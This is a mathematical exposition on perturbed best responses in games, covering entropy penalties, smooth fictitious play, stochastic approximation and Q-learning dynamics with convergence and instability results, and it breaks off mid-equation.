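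### Every random shock has a matching penalty

A player has n actions with payoffs u₁ to uₙ. Each payoff uᵢ receives a random shock εᵢ, and the player takes the action with the largest uᵢ + εᵢ. Let Cᵢ(u) be the probability that the player takes action i. Economists call this the additive random utility model.

The theorem assumes that the shocks have a joint density that is positive everywhere and that C is continuously differentiable. The shocks may be correlated, and their distributions may differ from one action to the next. Then there is a fixed function V of the probabilities such that C(u) is the distribution p that maximises

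Σ pᵢuᵢ − V(p).

The penalty V is strictly convex, and its slope becomes infinite at the edge of the set of distributions, so every action keeps a positive probability, as it does with entropy. For Gumbel shocks of scale τ, V equals −τH.

The proof has three steps. Suppose first that uⱼ rises by a small amount δ. The player switches from i to j in exactly the draws where i was first and j was less than δ behind. If uᵢ rises by δ instead, the player switches from j to i in the draws where j was first and i was less than δ behind. To first order, both events have probability δ times the density of draws in which i and j tie for first place. So ∂Cᵢ/∂uⱼ = ∂Cⱼ/∂uᵢ, and both are negative. For the logit response they equal −σᵢσⱼ/τ.

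A set of functions with symmetric derivatives is the gradient of a single function W. Here W(u) is the average of the largest total, E[max(uⱼ + εⱼ)], whenever that average is finite. Raising uᵢ a little raises the largest total only in the draws where the player chooses i, so the derivative of W with respect to uᵢ is Cᵢ. W is convex because it is an average of maxima of linear functions.

The last step builds V from W by a Legendre transform:

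V(p) = max over u of [Σ pᵢuᵢ − W(u)].

By this definition, Σ pᵢuᵢ − V(p) is at most W(u) for all p and u. The two are equal only if u solves the maximisation that defines V(p), which requires p to equal the gradient of W at u, which is C(u). Therefore C(u) is the unique maximiser, as the theorem states. Hofbauer and Sandholm note that discrete choice theorists already knew the first two steps and that the third appears to be new.

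Hofbauer and Sandholm computed the transform for the logit response in an earlier working paper, *Evolution and Learning in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (2001). In this case, W is the soft value τ log Σ exp(uᵢ/τ), and its transform is τ Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The entropy bonus, −V(p), equals the average shock on the chosen action. This is because the average of the largest total is the average payoff of the chosen action plus the average shock on it, and W = Σ pᵢuᵢ − V(p) divides the same quantity into the average payoff and the entropy bonus. In the earlier example with payoffs 1, 0.5 and 0 and τ = 1, the bonus was 1.020. A player with Gumbel shocks of scale 1 and mean zero would receive an average shock of 1.020 on the chosen action, because actions with high shocks are more likely to be chosen.

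With two actions the penalty is easy to find. Let x be the probability of the first action, d its payoff advantage, and F the distribution function of ε₂ − ε₁. Then x = F(d), while the maximisation requires V′(x) = d, so V′ is the inverse of F. Three common shocks give these penalties:

| Distribution of the shock to the payoff difference | Probability x of the first action | Penalty V(x) |
|---|---|---|
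| uniform between −s and s | (d + s)/(2s), kept between 0 and 1 | −s·x(1 − x) |
| normal with standard deviation s | Φ(d/s) | −s·φ(Φ⁻¹(x)) |
| logistic with scale τ (the difference of two Gumbel shocks) | 1/(1 + exp(−d/τ)) | −τH |

Here φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal. The first row is the uniform shock used earlier for matching pennies, with s = 0.1. At q = 0.51 the row player's advantage from heads is 0.04, and maximising 0.04x + 0.1x(1 − x) gives x = 0.7, the same probability as before. The uniform density is zero outside its range, so it doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions, but later authors extended the theorem to such shocks. Its penalty has a finite slope at x = 0 and x = 1, so the player drops an action altogether once its disadvantage exceeds 0.1.

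### Penalties with no matching shock

The converse holds with two actions, since the inverse of V′ is then always a distribution function. It fails with four or more actions, where Hofbauer and Sandholm proved that the logarithmic penalty −Σ log pᵢ meets all the conditions on V but matches no random shock.

Their argument looks at three actions i, j and k. Under random shocks, a rise in uⱼ takes probability from i in the draws where i and j nearly tie for first place. If uₖ is higher, k beats both of them more often and there are fewer such draws, so i loses less to j. The logarithmic penalty can do the opposite. The effect of uₖ on i's loss has the sign of

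pᵢ + pⱼ + pₖ − Σpₗ³/Σpₗ²,

where a negative value means that i loses more. Suppose a fourth action has probability 0.85 and the other three have 0.05 each. The expression is then 0.15 − 0.84, which is negative, and no random shock can produce that. With only three actions the first three terms add up to 1 and the expression is always positive.

Computer scientists met the same obstacle when they studied bandit problems, in which a learner sees only the payoff of the action it chose. *Follow the perturbed leader*, which adds random noise to each action's total and picks the highest, is the random counterpart of follow-the-regularised-leader. *On the Optimality of Perturbations in Stochastic and Adversarial Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2019) proves that, with four or more actions, no noise reproduces the Tsallis entropy, a relative of Shannon entropy with better worst-case guarantees for bandits.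 *Revisiting Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader with Unbounded Perturbations in Bandit Problems* (Lee, Ito and colleagues, 2025) reports that noise with suitably heavy tails still achieves the same optimal order of regret, though its choice probabilities differ. Noise also often takes less computation, because the learner only has to find a maximum.

Penalties are thus the larger family, and much of the mathematics can be done with penalties alone. *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (2026) uses only convex duality to derive the choice probabilities as the gradient of the maximised value W, without assuming a random shock.

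Suppose a player chooses each action with probability w(uᵢ)/Σ w(uⱼ), where w is an increasing, differentiable function with positive values. Hofbauer and Sandholm proved that such a rule can come from a random shock or an admissible penalty only if it is the logit response, which only the entropy penalty produces. The derivatives of the choice probabilities with respect to payoffs must be symmetric, so w′(uᵢ)w(uⱼ) = w(uᵢ)w′(uⱼ) for every pair of payoffs. The ratio w′/w must then be constant, so w is exponential. A rule that weights actions by the square of their payoffs, for example, does not maximise expected payoff minus any admissible penalty.

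### From random rounds to a differential equation

Let zₜ be the list of all players' average strategies after t rounds, and let B(z) be the list of their perturbed best responses to z. As before, the expected change in one round is

E[zₜ₊₁ − zₜ] = (B(zₜ) − zₜ)/(t + 1).

The actual change also has a random part, because players draw actions rather than play probabilities. That part has mean zero given the past. The step sizes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have an infinite sum, so the averages can travel any distance. Their squares have a finite sum, so the total noise still to come shrinks to nothing. Over any fixed stretch of the right clock, the averages therefore follow the solutions of

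dx/ds = B(x) − x

more and more closely. This is the perturbed best-response dynamic, and the method of studying a random process through such an equation is stochastic approximation. The clock s runs like log t. One unit of s takes the players from round 100 to round 272, and the next one takes them to round 739.

With logit responses, the rest points of the dynamic are the quantal response equilibria. Even if every solution of the dynamic reaches a rest point, the random process may not settle at one. Hofbauer and Sandholm illustrate this with a flow that runs clockwise around a circle and stops at a single point, where every solution ends. The random process also slows down near that point, but chance draws eventually carry the process past it, and another circuit begins.

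Benaïm and Hirsch's *Mixed Equilibria and Dynamical Systems Arising from Fictitious Play in Perturbed Games* (1999) addresses this problem by describing the possible limits of the random process. The process can end up only in sets of points that the flow could keep revisiting if small shocks hit it at isolated moments. These points are called chain recurrent, and in the circle example they fill the whole circle. Under mild conditions on the shocks, the process has a positive chance of ending in any given attractor of the flow and no chance of converging to a linearly unstable rest point. The remaining task is to find which points are chain recurrent in each class of games.

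### Where smooth play converges

Hofbauer and Sandholm did this for four classes of games:

| Class of games | Defining property | Where the averages go |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum | One player's gain is the other's loss | The only rest point |
| Symmetric two-player, with an interior evolutionarily stable strategy | A mix of all actions does better than any nearby mix that invades it | The only rest point |
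| Potential | One function tracks every player's incentive to switch | A connected set of rest points, and in typical cases a single stable one |
| Supermodular | A higher action becomes more attractive when others choose higher actions | The rest point if it is unique; otherwise proved in 2002 only for small games |

In the second class, players come from one population and learn from a shared record of play. In one such game, two players each get a payoff of 1 if they choose different actions and 0 otherwise. The rarer action has the higher expected payoff, which pushes the population back to an even mix.

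Behaviour converges along with the averages. Regret bounds don't guarantee this, because they only limit how exploitable the averages are. In zero-sum games, the limit is also a single point, even if the game has many Nash equilibria. In Moon's game with a region of equilibrium strategies, ordinary fictitious play may never settle on one of them, but logit players converge to the profile in which the row player mixes evenly.

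For zero-sum games the proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every solution until it reaches a rest point. Hofbauer and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games*, add up how much each player could still gain, in payoff minus penalty, by moving to the perturbed best response. With entropy, each player's gap is τ times a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Write D(p, r) for Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/rᵢ), x and y for the two average strategies, and σ(y) and σ(x) for the row and column players' logit responses. The function is

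L = τD(x, σ(y)) + τD(y, σ(x)).

Each player's gap changes for two reasons, the player's own movement and the opponent's. If A is the row player's payoff matrix and a dot marks a rate of change, the opponent's movement changes the row player's gap by ẋ·Aẏ and the column player's by −ẋ·Aẏ. These cancel because the game is zero-sum. What is left is

dL/ds = −L − τD(σ(y), x) − τD(σ(x), y).

Divergences are never negative, so L falls at least as fast as e^(−s). Since s grows like log t, this bound shrinks like 1/t, where t is the number of rounds. This ignores the noise from the players' random draws.

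The argument also works for games that become zero-sum after rescaling one player's payoffs or adding amounts that the player cannot influence. This includes the version of matching pennies in which the row player earns 3 for matching on heads, so its players converge to the QRE given earlier. Hofbauer and Hopkins point out that almost every two-player game with two actions per player can be rescaled so that it is zero-sum or gives both players the same payoff.

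In the second kind of game, the two cross terms add instead of cancelling, so the proof needs a different function, the expected potential plus τ times each player's entropy. This function rises along every solution. Its critical points are the rest points, and coordination games can have several. At low temperatures, the rest points near fully mixed equilibria are saddles, so players in the stag hunt almost surely end up near one of the two pure equilibria.

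Supermodular games have no such function in general, so Hofbauer and Sandholm used the ordering of actions instead. If the opponents shift probability towards higher actions, so does the perturbed best response, and a solution that starts above another stays above it. Almost all solutions of such systems converge, but there can be exceptions. For example, suppose five players stand in a ring, and each earns 1 for matching the next player and 0 otherwise. With logit responses and τ below about 0.155, some starting points lead to a permanent cycle, although these points form a set of measure zero.

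That left open whether the random process could get stuck on such a set. Benaïm and Faure (2010), in *Stochastic Approximation, Cooperative Dynamics and Supermodular Games*, proved that it cannot in any strictly supermodular game, because the noise in the players' draws pushes the averages off the set. With logit responses, the averages converge with probability one to a single rest point that is not linearly unstable. This result depends on the shocks being random. The proof covers entropy, which has a random counterpart, but fails for some deterministic penalties because they break the ordering.

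### Where it fails

In a game that Jordan published in 1993, three players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. Each player gets 1 for succeeding and −1 for failing. In the only equilibrium, every player chooses heads or tails with equal probability, and this is also the only rest point of the perturbed dynamic.

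Benaïm and Hirsch showed that the size of the shocks decides whether players reach it. For logit responses, a small change in one player's average changes the response of the player who watches it by 1/τ times as much. Following this effect round the ring gives the eigenvalues of the dynamic at the rest point, which are the rates at which small deviations grow or shrink:

−1 − 1/τ and −1 + 1/(2τ) ± i√3/(2τ).

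The real part of the second pair is positive when τ is below ½. In that case the averages almost surely approach a periodic orbit instead of converging to the even mix. Each circuit takes a fixed time on the logarithmic clock, so the number of rounds it takes is a fixed multiple of the number played before it, as in Shapley's game. When τ is above ½, another of their theorems applies and the averages almost surely converge.

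Shapley's game has a similar threshold. At the even mix, the largest real part of any eigenvalue is −1 + 1/(6τ), so the rest point is unstable when τ is below 1/6. Adding a payoff of ¼ for both players on the diagonal lowers the threshold to 1/12. Fudenberg and Levine's temperature of 0.025 was well within the unstable range, which explains the cycling in their simulation.

Hofbauer and Hopkins asked which two-player games have a mixed equilibrium that is stable however the players perturb their payoffs. Near a rest point, they write the linearised dynamic as M/τ − I, where M combines the payoffs with the curvature of the penalty and the identity matrix I comes from the averaging. The diagonal entries of M add up to zero, so its eigenvalues do too. Either at least one eigenvalue has a positive real part, which makes the rest point unstable at low temperatures, or all of them have real part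 zero. They proved that, for an isolated equilibrium in which both players use every action, only rescaled zero-sum games avoid instability under every admissible penalty. In games that can be rescaled so that both players receive the same payoff, such an equilibrium is unstable at low temperatures whatever the penalty. In some other games with three or more actions per player, its stability depends on the penalty. Hofbauer and Hopkins conjectured, but could not prove, that the zero-sum result still holds when only penalties that match a random shock are allowed.

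### What entropy does and what averaging does

Two-player matching pennies shows the two parts of M/τ − I separately. Payoffs are 1 and −1, p and q are the row and column players' average shares of heads, and both use logit responses. The row player's advantage from heads is 4q − 2, so near q = ½ the logit probability of heads changes by 1/τ times any change in q. The column player's response to p has the same slope with the opposite sign. The linearised dynamic and its eigenvalues are

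| | Effect of p | Effect of q |
|---|---|---|
| **Rate of change of p** | −1 | 1/τ |
| **Rate of change of q** | −1/τ | −1 |

and −1 ± i/τ. The real part is −1 at every temperature, so the even mix is always locally stable. The imaginary part makes the players circle it, faster at lower temperatures. At τ = 0.1, one circuit takes 0.63 units on the logarithmic clock. During that time the number of rounds grows by a factor of 1.87 and the distance from equilibrium falls by nearly half.

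Without the averaging, each player responds directly to the other's latest mixed strategy. The eigenvalues of this repeated map are ±i/τ. Each round multiplies a small deviation by 1/τ, so the even mix is locally stable for τ above 1 and unstable for τ below 1. If τ = 0.5 and the row player starts at 0.55 and the column player at 0.50, then in each round one player is at 0.50 and the other is away from it, by 0.05, 0.10, 0.19, 0.32 and 0.43 in turn. Play approaches a four-round cycle in which that distance is about 0.48. The entropy term still makes both players randomise, but they are almost as predictable as players who use exact best responses.

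An intermediate case keeps a running average with a fixed step a, so that the new average is 1 − a times the old one plus a times the latest response. Hofbauer and Hopkins mention fixed steps as a model of players who give more weight to recent experience. The eigenvalues are 1 − a ± ia/τ, and small deviations shrink if (1 − a)² + a²/τ² is below 1, which means

a < 2τ²/(1 + τ²).

| Temperature τ | Growth of a small deviation per round without averaging | Fixed step must be below | Rounds until a step of 1/t is small enough |
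|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.077 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.0198 | 51 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.0002 | 5,001 |

Entropy makes the response continuous, with a slope of 1/τ, and lets the players actually play a mixed strategy. Averaging moves play towards equilibrium. A high temperature can stabilise play without averaging, but in most games it also moves the QRE away from the Nash equilibrium. At low temperatures the largest stable step is about 2τ², while the bound on what a player loses by using a logit response is proportional to τ. Making that bound ten times tighter therefore requires steps about a hundred times smaller.

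Steps of 1/t eventually fall below any such limit, so smooth fictitious play needs no tuning here. With a fixed step, the noise also never averages out when players see each other's actions instead of their probabilities. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2005), in *Evolution in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, analysed a related process in which N players revise their actions one at a time, so each revision moves the population by 1/N. This process cannot converge to a point, but in zero-sum games and some others it spends nearly all its time close to the rest point when N is large. In matching pennies at τ = 0.1, the linear approximation gives each player's average a long-run standard deviation of about 0.03 around one half when a = 0.005, and about 0.008 when a = 0.0005.

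## Learning from rewards alone: Q-learning in repeated games, 2002–2016

In smooth fictitious play, each player must see the other players' actions in every round and know their own payoff table. Commuters choosing between two roads have neither kind of information and learn only how long that day's drive took. Reinforcement learning is designed for this situation. Leslie and Collins (2003), in *Convergent multiple-timescales reinforcement learning algorithms in normal form games*, started from the observation that smooth fictitious play uses the opponents' actions and the payoff table only to calculate the expected payoff of each of the player's own actions. A player can also estimate these expected payoffs from rewards.

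The standard way to do this is Q-learning. After playing action a and receiving reward R, the player moves the estimate for that action a little towards the reward:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + μ(R − Q(a)).

In a Markov decision process, the target also includes the discounted value of the next state, but a repeated matrix game has only one state, so the reward alone is enough as the target. The estimates converge to the true expected payoffs if the environment doesn't change, the player keeps trying every action, and the step size μ shrinks at a suitable rate.

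In a game, the environment changes because the opponents are learning too. In 1998, Claus and Boutilier combined Q-learning's estimates with a softmax choice for games in which all players receive the same reward. Littman and Stone then pointed out that in other games the estimates may not change fast enough to keep up with the opponents.

### Fast estimates and slow strategies

Leslie and Collins dealt with this by slowing the strategies down. Each player stores a mixed strategy x as well as the estimates Q, and draws an action from x in each round. After the reward arrives, the player makes two updates:

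Q(a) ← Q(a) + μₜ(R − Q(a)) for the action just played,

x ← x + λₜ(σ(Q) − x),

where σ(Q) is the logit response to the estimates. Both step sizes shrink in the way that stochastic approximation requires, and the ratio λₜ/μₜ goes to zero. Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of method actor–critic: the critic estimates values and the actor adjusts the strategy.

Suppose μₜ = t^(−0.6) and λₜ = 1/t. After 100,000 rounds, μₜ is 0.001 and λₜ is 0.00001. Each estimate is then roughly an average of the last thousand rewards from its action, and no strategy can move by more than about one percentage point over a thousand rounds. The opponents are therefore nearly stationary while the estimates are being formed. This approximation keeps improving, because the ratio λₜ/μₜ falls from 0.01 at that point to about 0.0016 by round ten million.

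Vivek Borkar showed in a 1997 paper that if the fast process would settle at a unique point whenever the slow one was held fixed, then in the long run the slow process behaves as if the fast one had already settled. With fixed strategies, the estimate Q(a) for action a moves on average at a rate of x(a)·(u(a) − Q(a)), where u(a) is the action's true expected payoff. Because the logit response gives every action positive probability, each estimate settles at the true payoff. Substituting the true payoffs into the second update gives the perturbed best-response dynamic, the same differential equation that governs smooth fictitious play.

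Leslie and Collins therefore showed that the players' strategies converge with probability one to a QRE, which they call a Nash distribution, in two-player zero-sum games and in games with any number of players who all receive the same payoff. The players need not know that they are in a game. Here the players' strategies themselves change slowly, whereas in smooth fictitious play the averages of past actions change slowly and the players respond to them at once.

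The two-timescale algorithm also has the failures of smooth fictitious play, in a slightly weaker form. In Jordan's three-player matching pennies at low temperature, the players' random draws keep smooth fictitious play from settling at the even mix. In the two-timescale algorithm, the randomness enters through the value estimates and its effect on the strategies fades, so Leslie and Collins could prove only that the probability of converging is less than one.

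### Players who learn at different speeds

Leslie and Collins found that they could remove both classic failures by letting each player's strategy move on its own timescale, still more slowly than the value estimates. In Shapley's game, suppose that the column player adapts much faster than the row player. The column player is then always close to the logit response to x, and the row player's strategy follows

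dx/ds = σ(σ(x)) − x,

where the inner σ is the column player's response and the outer one the row player's. At the even mix, the eigenvalues of this equation have real part −1 − 1/(18τ²), which is negative at every temperature. With equal speeds, the even mix is unstable below τ = 1/6. Leslie and Collins proved that it attracts play from every starting point when the speeds differ.

Jordan's game works similarly. If the slowest player favours heads, the fast players adjust around the ring until the slowest player's best reply is tails, so that player chooses heads less often. When all the players learn simultaneously, each responds to strategies that have changed by the time the response takes effect.

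The players don't need to agree on who learns slowly. Each can draw an exponent ρ at random from between ½ and 1 and use λₜ = t^(−ρ), since two players almost never draw the same number. But the proof requires that the faster players have a unique point to converge to whenever the slower ones are held fixed. Two-player games always meet this condition, but games with more players in which everyone receives the same payoff often don't, because the faster players may have several ways to coordinate.

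*Reinforcement learning in games* (Leslie, 2004), a doctoral thesis, gives an example where the order of the players' learning speeds matters. Player 2 wants to differ from player 1, while players 1 and 3 score only if both match player 2. The theorem's condition holds if player 1 or player 3 learns slowest. If player 2 learns slowest, players 1 and 3 face a coordination game with more than one rest point at low temperatures, and the theorem no longer applies.

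### Doing without a stored strategy

Most Q-learning programs store only the values and compute the choice probabilities from them. Leslie and Collins (2005), in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games*, showed that such learners cannot generally play a Nash equilibrium. In a mixed equilibrium every action in use has the same expected payoff, so the player cannot work out the mixing probabilities from the values. In the version of matching pennies where the row player earns 3 for matching on heads, the column player should show heads one third of the time, but a softmax of two equal values gives one half. In the QRE, a small difference in payoffs determines the mix. At τ = 0.1 the row player shows heads with probability 0.517, which gives the column player's tails an advantage of about 0.07, and the logit response to that advantage is to show heads about one third of the time.

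In individual Q-learning, each player draws an action from σ(Q) and updates the value of the action played by

Q(a) ← Q(a) + λₜ(R − Q(a))/σ(a),

where σ(a) is the probability with which the player chose it. Fudenberg and Levine had suggested the division in 1998. An action that the player chooses one time in ten gets a tenth as many updates, each ten times as large, so on average every estimate moves at the same speed:

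dQ/ds = u − Q.

This equation contains smooth fictitious play. Let A be the row player's payoff matrix, and suppose that the row player's values happen to be the expected payoffs Aŷ against some column strategy ŷ. The column player's values likewise correspond to a row strategy x̂. The column player now uses σ(x̂), the logit response to x̂, so the row player's values change at the rate

Aσ(x̂) − Aŷ = A(σ(x̂) − ŷ).

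The values would change exactly this way if ŷ were the average of the column player's past actions and followed the perturbed best-response dynamic. The row player has never seen those actions, but behaves as if it had recorded them. If the initial values don't correspond to any strategy of the opponent, the mismatch decays as e^(−s), which is 1/t for steps of size 1/t. The argument works only for two players because it requires each player's payoffs to be linear in the opponent's strategy.

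Leslie and Collins used this to prove convergence to a QRE in two-player zero-sum games and in two-player games with identical payoffs. In Leslie's simulation of Shapley's game at τ = 0.1, the strategies of individual Q-learners follow a cycle, as the theory predicts, but converge when the two players learn at different rates.

The proofs assume that the values stay bounded, which is hard to verify because each update is divided by the action's probability. An action with probability 0.001 has its update multiplied by a thousand. In *Entropy-driven dynamics and robust learning procedures in games*, Coucheney, Gaujal and Mertikopoulos (2013) calculated that the variance of the noise can grow exponentially with the size of the values, so the usual theorems apply only once the values have been shown to stay bounded. Leslie reported no such trouble in practice.

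### The Q-learning dynamics

Several researchers reached the same subject from the other side, by asking how the choice probabilities of Q-learners move. Sato and Crutchfield in 2003, and Tuyls and colleagues in papers of the same period, derived a differential equation for them. The version in Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, starts from players who update all their values in every round with a fixed learning rate α,

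Q ← (1 − α)Q + αu,

where u lists the expected payoffs against the others' current strategies, and who then play x, the logit response to Q. For small α the values move at the rate α(u − Q). The logarithm of xᵢ is Qᵢ/τ minus a term common to all actions. Differentiating it gives

ẋᵢ/xᵢ = (1/τ)(Q̇ᵢ − Σ xⱼQ̇ⱼ) = (α/τ)[uᵢ − Σ xⱼuⱼ − (Qᵢ − Σ xⱼQⱼ)].

The values can now be eliminated, because Qᵢ equals τ log xᵢ plus the same common term, which cancels:

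ẋᵢ = (α/τ)·xᵢ[uᵢ − Σ xⱼuⱼ − τ(log xᵢ − Σ xⱼ log xⱼ)].

The usual form of the Q-learning dynamics drops the factor α/τ by changing the unit of time. The first part of the bracket is the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which a type's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. The second part comes from entropy and pushes the strategy towards an even mix of actions.

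Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, noted that the whole equation is also a replicator equation for a modified game, in which each player's payoff includes τ times the entropy of that player's own strategy. The logit response maximises this modified payoff.

### Hopkins's comparison

In the reinforcement learning model that Ido Erev and Alvin Roth fitted to data from economics experiments, a player adds each reward to a running score for the action that earned it, and chooses actions in proportion to their scores. Hopkins (2002), in *Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games*, showed that the expected motion of both this model and fictitious play follows a perturbed replicator equation, even though only fictitious play requires a player to form beliefs and optimise.

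In smooth fictitious play, the average payoffs ū correspond to the values. With two players, they change at the rate u − ū in logarithmic time, so the choice probabilities follow the equation above with α = 1.

For the reinforcement learner, let S be the sum of all the scores. With probability xᵢ the player chooses action i, and its probability rises by about uᵢ(1 − xᵢ)/S. With probability xⱼ the player chooses another action j, and the probability of i falls by about xᵢuⱼ/S. These changes average to

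xᵢ(uᵢ − Σ xⱼuⱼ)/S,

the replicator equation with a step of 1/S. Experimentation, in which the player credits part of each reward to the other actions, adds the perturbation.

Hopkins also proved that if a mixed equilibrium is locally stable under stochastic fictitious play, it is locally stable under perturbed reinforcement learning. The main observable difference is that stochastic fictitious play learns faster. The calculation above suggests why. After t rounds S is roughly t times the average payoff, so with an average payoff of 1, reinforcement learning has a step of about 1/t. Fictitious play has a step of 1/(τt), which is about ten times as large when τ = 0.1. It may therefore be hard to tell from long-run behaviour in a laboratory game whether the subjects form beliefs or just repeat what has worked.

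### Stability and speed

The Q-learning dynamics and the perturbed best-response dynamic have the same rest points among strategies that use every action. The Q-learning bracket is zero for every action only if uᵢ − τ log xᵢ is the same for all i, which makes xᵢ proportional to exp(uᵢ/τ). This is the logit response, so these rest points are the quantal response equilibria. The Q-learning equation also has rest points where some actions have zero probability, but softmax players with finite values can never reach them.

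Stability at a QRE takes one more step. Write bᵢ for uᵢ − τ log xᵢ, so that the dynamics in the usual form are ẋᵢ = xᵢ(bᵢ − Σ xⱼbⱼ). Move every player's strategy away from the QRE by a small amount ξ, whose entries add up to zero for each player. Payoffs change by δuᵢ, and bᵢ changes by δuᵢ − τξᵢ/xᵢ. Since all the bᵢ were equal before the move, only these changes matter, and to first order

ẋᵢ = xᵢ(δuᵢ − Σ xⱼδuⱼ) − τξᵢ.

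The first term is Mξ, where M is the matrix from Hofbauer and Hopkins and Mξ/τ is the change in the logit responses. The Jacobian of the Q-learning dynamics is therefore M − τI, and that of the perturbed best-response dynamic is M/τ − I. If all players have the same temperature, the first Jacobian is τ times the second. The real parts of their eigenvalues then have the same signs, so a QRE that is linearly stable under one dynamic is linearly stable under the other.

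In matching pennies the row player's share of heads p obeys

ṗ = p(1 − p)[4q − 2 − τ log(p/(1 − p))],

and the column player's share q obeys the same equation with the payoff term reversed. At the even mix the slopes are −τ and 1 for the row player and −1 and −τ for the column player, which gives eigenvalues of −τ ± i. These are τ times the −1 ± i/τ found earlier for smooth fictitious play.

| | Perturbed best-response dynamic | Q-learning dynamics |
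|---|---|---|
| What moves | average of past play | strategy now in use |
| Jacobian at a QRE | M/τ − I | M − τI |
| Eigenvalues in matching pennies | −1 ± i/τ | −τ ± i |
| Rates of change of p and q at p = 0.9, q = 0.5, τ = 0.5 | −0.40 and −0.46 | −0.10 and −0.40 |

The last row shows that the two differ away from equilibrium. From the same starting point, one moves both shares at similar speeds, while the other moves q four times as fast as p. A Q-learner who plays heads with probability 0.9 has values that strongly favour heads, and has to unlearn them first.

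Even so, the two equations can describe the same pair of players. If the averages x and y follow the perturbed best-response dynamic, then the strategies in use, σ(y) and σ(x), follow the Q-learning dynamics 1/τ times as fast. The Jacobians differ by a factor of τ because the equations scale time differently. Q-learners who share a learning rate α move at α/τ times the speed of the usual Q-learning equation, which cancels the factor τ.

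With unequal temperatures, changing the clock is no longer harmless. Each player's rows of the Jacobian are multiplied by that player's own temperature, and this can change the signs of the eigenvalues. Two players with two actions each are too few for it to happen. In Jordan's three-player ring with payoffs of 1 and −1, the even mix is stable under the perturbed best-response dynamic if

8τ₁τ₂τ₃ > 1,

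and under the Q-learning dynamics if

(τ₁ + τ₂)(τ₂ + τ₃)(τ₃ + τ₁) > 1.

Both conditions reduce to τ > ½ when the temperatures are equal. At temperatures of 1, 1 and 0.1, the left sides are 0.8 and 2.42, so the even mix is unstable under the first condition and stable under the second. Dropping α/τ gives each player a learning rate proportional to its temperature, so the third player learns ten times as slowly as the others. Leslie and Collins stabilised the same game with larger differences in learning speed. If all three players use the same small learning rate, the condition for smooth fictitious play applies instead.

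### Fictitious play with a fading memory

For two players, the connection is exact even in discrete time. Suppose that both have a fixed learning rate α and see the expected payoff of every action in each round. Let A again be the row player's payoff matrix and yₜ the column player's strategy in round t. The row player's values obey

Qₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)Qₜ + αAyₜ.

If the initial values are Aŷ₀ for some strategy ŷ₀, then Qₜ = Aŷₜ in every later round, where

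ŷₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)ŷₜ + αyₜ.

Here ŷ is a weighted average of the column player's past strategies, in which a strategy from k rounds before the latest has weight α(1 − α)^k. The row player plays the logit response to ŷ. This is smooth fictitious play with exponentially decaying weights on past observations instead of equal weights. At α = 0.1, the latest seven rounds carry just over half the weight. Other initial values add an error that shrinks to 1 − α times its previous size each round.

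Economists study this kind of memory in papers such as *Stochastic Stability in Discounted Stochastic Fictitious Play*. Camerer and Ho had built a similar equivalence into a model of human learning in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games*. One of the model's parameters is the weight that players put on what their unused actions would have earned. When this weight is one and the discount rates match, the reinforcement of each action equals its expected payoff under fictitious play with fading memory. Their estimates of the weight from three sets of experiments were generally around one half, and the data generally rejected both pure reinforcement and pure belief learning.

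The limit on fixed steps in matching pennies, 2τ²/(1 + τ²), therefore also applies to the learning rate α. With α = 0.1, the even mix is stable only if the temperature τ is above 0.23. The Q-learning dynamics assume a vanishingly small α, so they predict stability at every positive temperature.

With three or more players the equivalence can fail, because the average of a product isn't always the product of the averages. Suppose two opponents both play heads in one round and both play tails in the next, and keep alternating. A Q-learner whose reward depends on whether they match learns that they always do. A fictitious player who keeps a separate record for each opponent estimates that each plays heads half the time, and so expects them to match only half the time. A player who sees only the reward of the chosen action also faces sampling noise. It follows the same equation on average, but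 with a fixed step size the noise never dies out.

### Temperature as forgetting

Coucheney and colleagues built the same dynamics without dividing by a temperature at all. Each player keeps a score for every action, a discounted sum of its payoffs in which a payoff loses a fraction of its weight per unit of time. The player then applies the plain softmax, exp(Sᵢ)/Σ exp(Sⱼ), to the scores. If the discount factor is λ and τ = log(1/λ), the scores obey

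Ṡ = u − τS,

and the choice probabilities follow the Q-learning dynamics in their usual form. The temperature is now the rate of forgetting. A constant payoff u builds up a score of u/τ, so a player with a short memory never accumulates large scores and never becomes very decisive. At τ = 0.1 a payoff loses half its weight in about seven units of time.

*Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2014) describes the case τ = 0, in which players forget nothing. If they choose by a softmax of their undiscounted total payoffs, their strategies follow the plain replicator equation. Entropy still shapes each choice, but the term that pulls strategies towards the centre disappears because the growing totals make the player ever more decisive. In matching pennies, the eigenvalues become ±i, and play circles the even mix without approaching it.

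Coucheney and colleagues connect this to volume. As the points in a small region of starting points follow the dynamics, the region's volume, measured in the differences between each player's scores, shrinks at the rate τ Σ(nₖ − 1), where nₖ is the number of actions of player k. In matching pennies the rate is 2τ, consistent with the eigenvalues −τ ± i, which sum to −2τ. With no forgetting the volume stays constant, so no mixed equilibrium can attract all the points around it. But shrinking volume doesn't guarantee convergence to a point, because a cycle also has zero volume.

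In potential games, the dynamics converge to quantal response equilibria if every player starts by giving every action positive probability. The proof uses the same increasing quantity as the proof for smooth fictitious play. Leonardos and Piliouras extended the result to players with different temperatures and to games in which the potential matches each player's incentives only up to a constant factor.

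Coucheney and colleagues also turned the equation into a learning rule that avoids the problem with unbounded values. The player updates the strategy directly from the reward R:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + γₜ[(1ᵢ − xᵢ)R − τxᵢ(log xᵢ − Σ xⱼ log xⱼ)],

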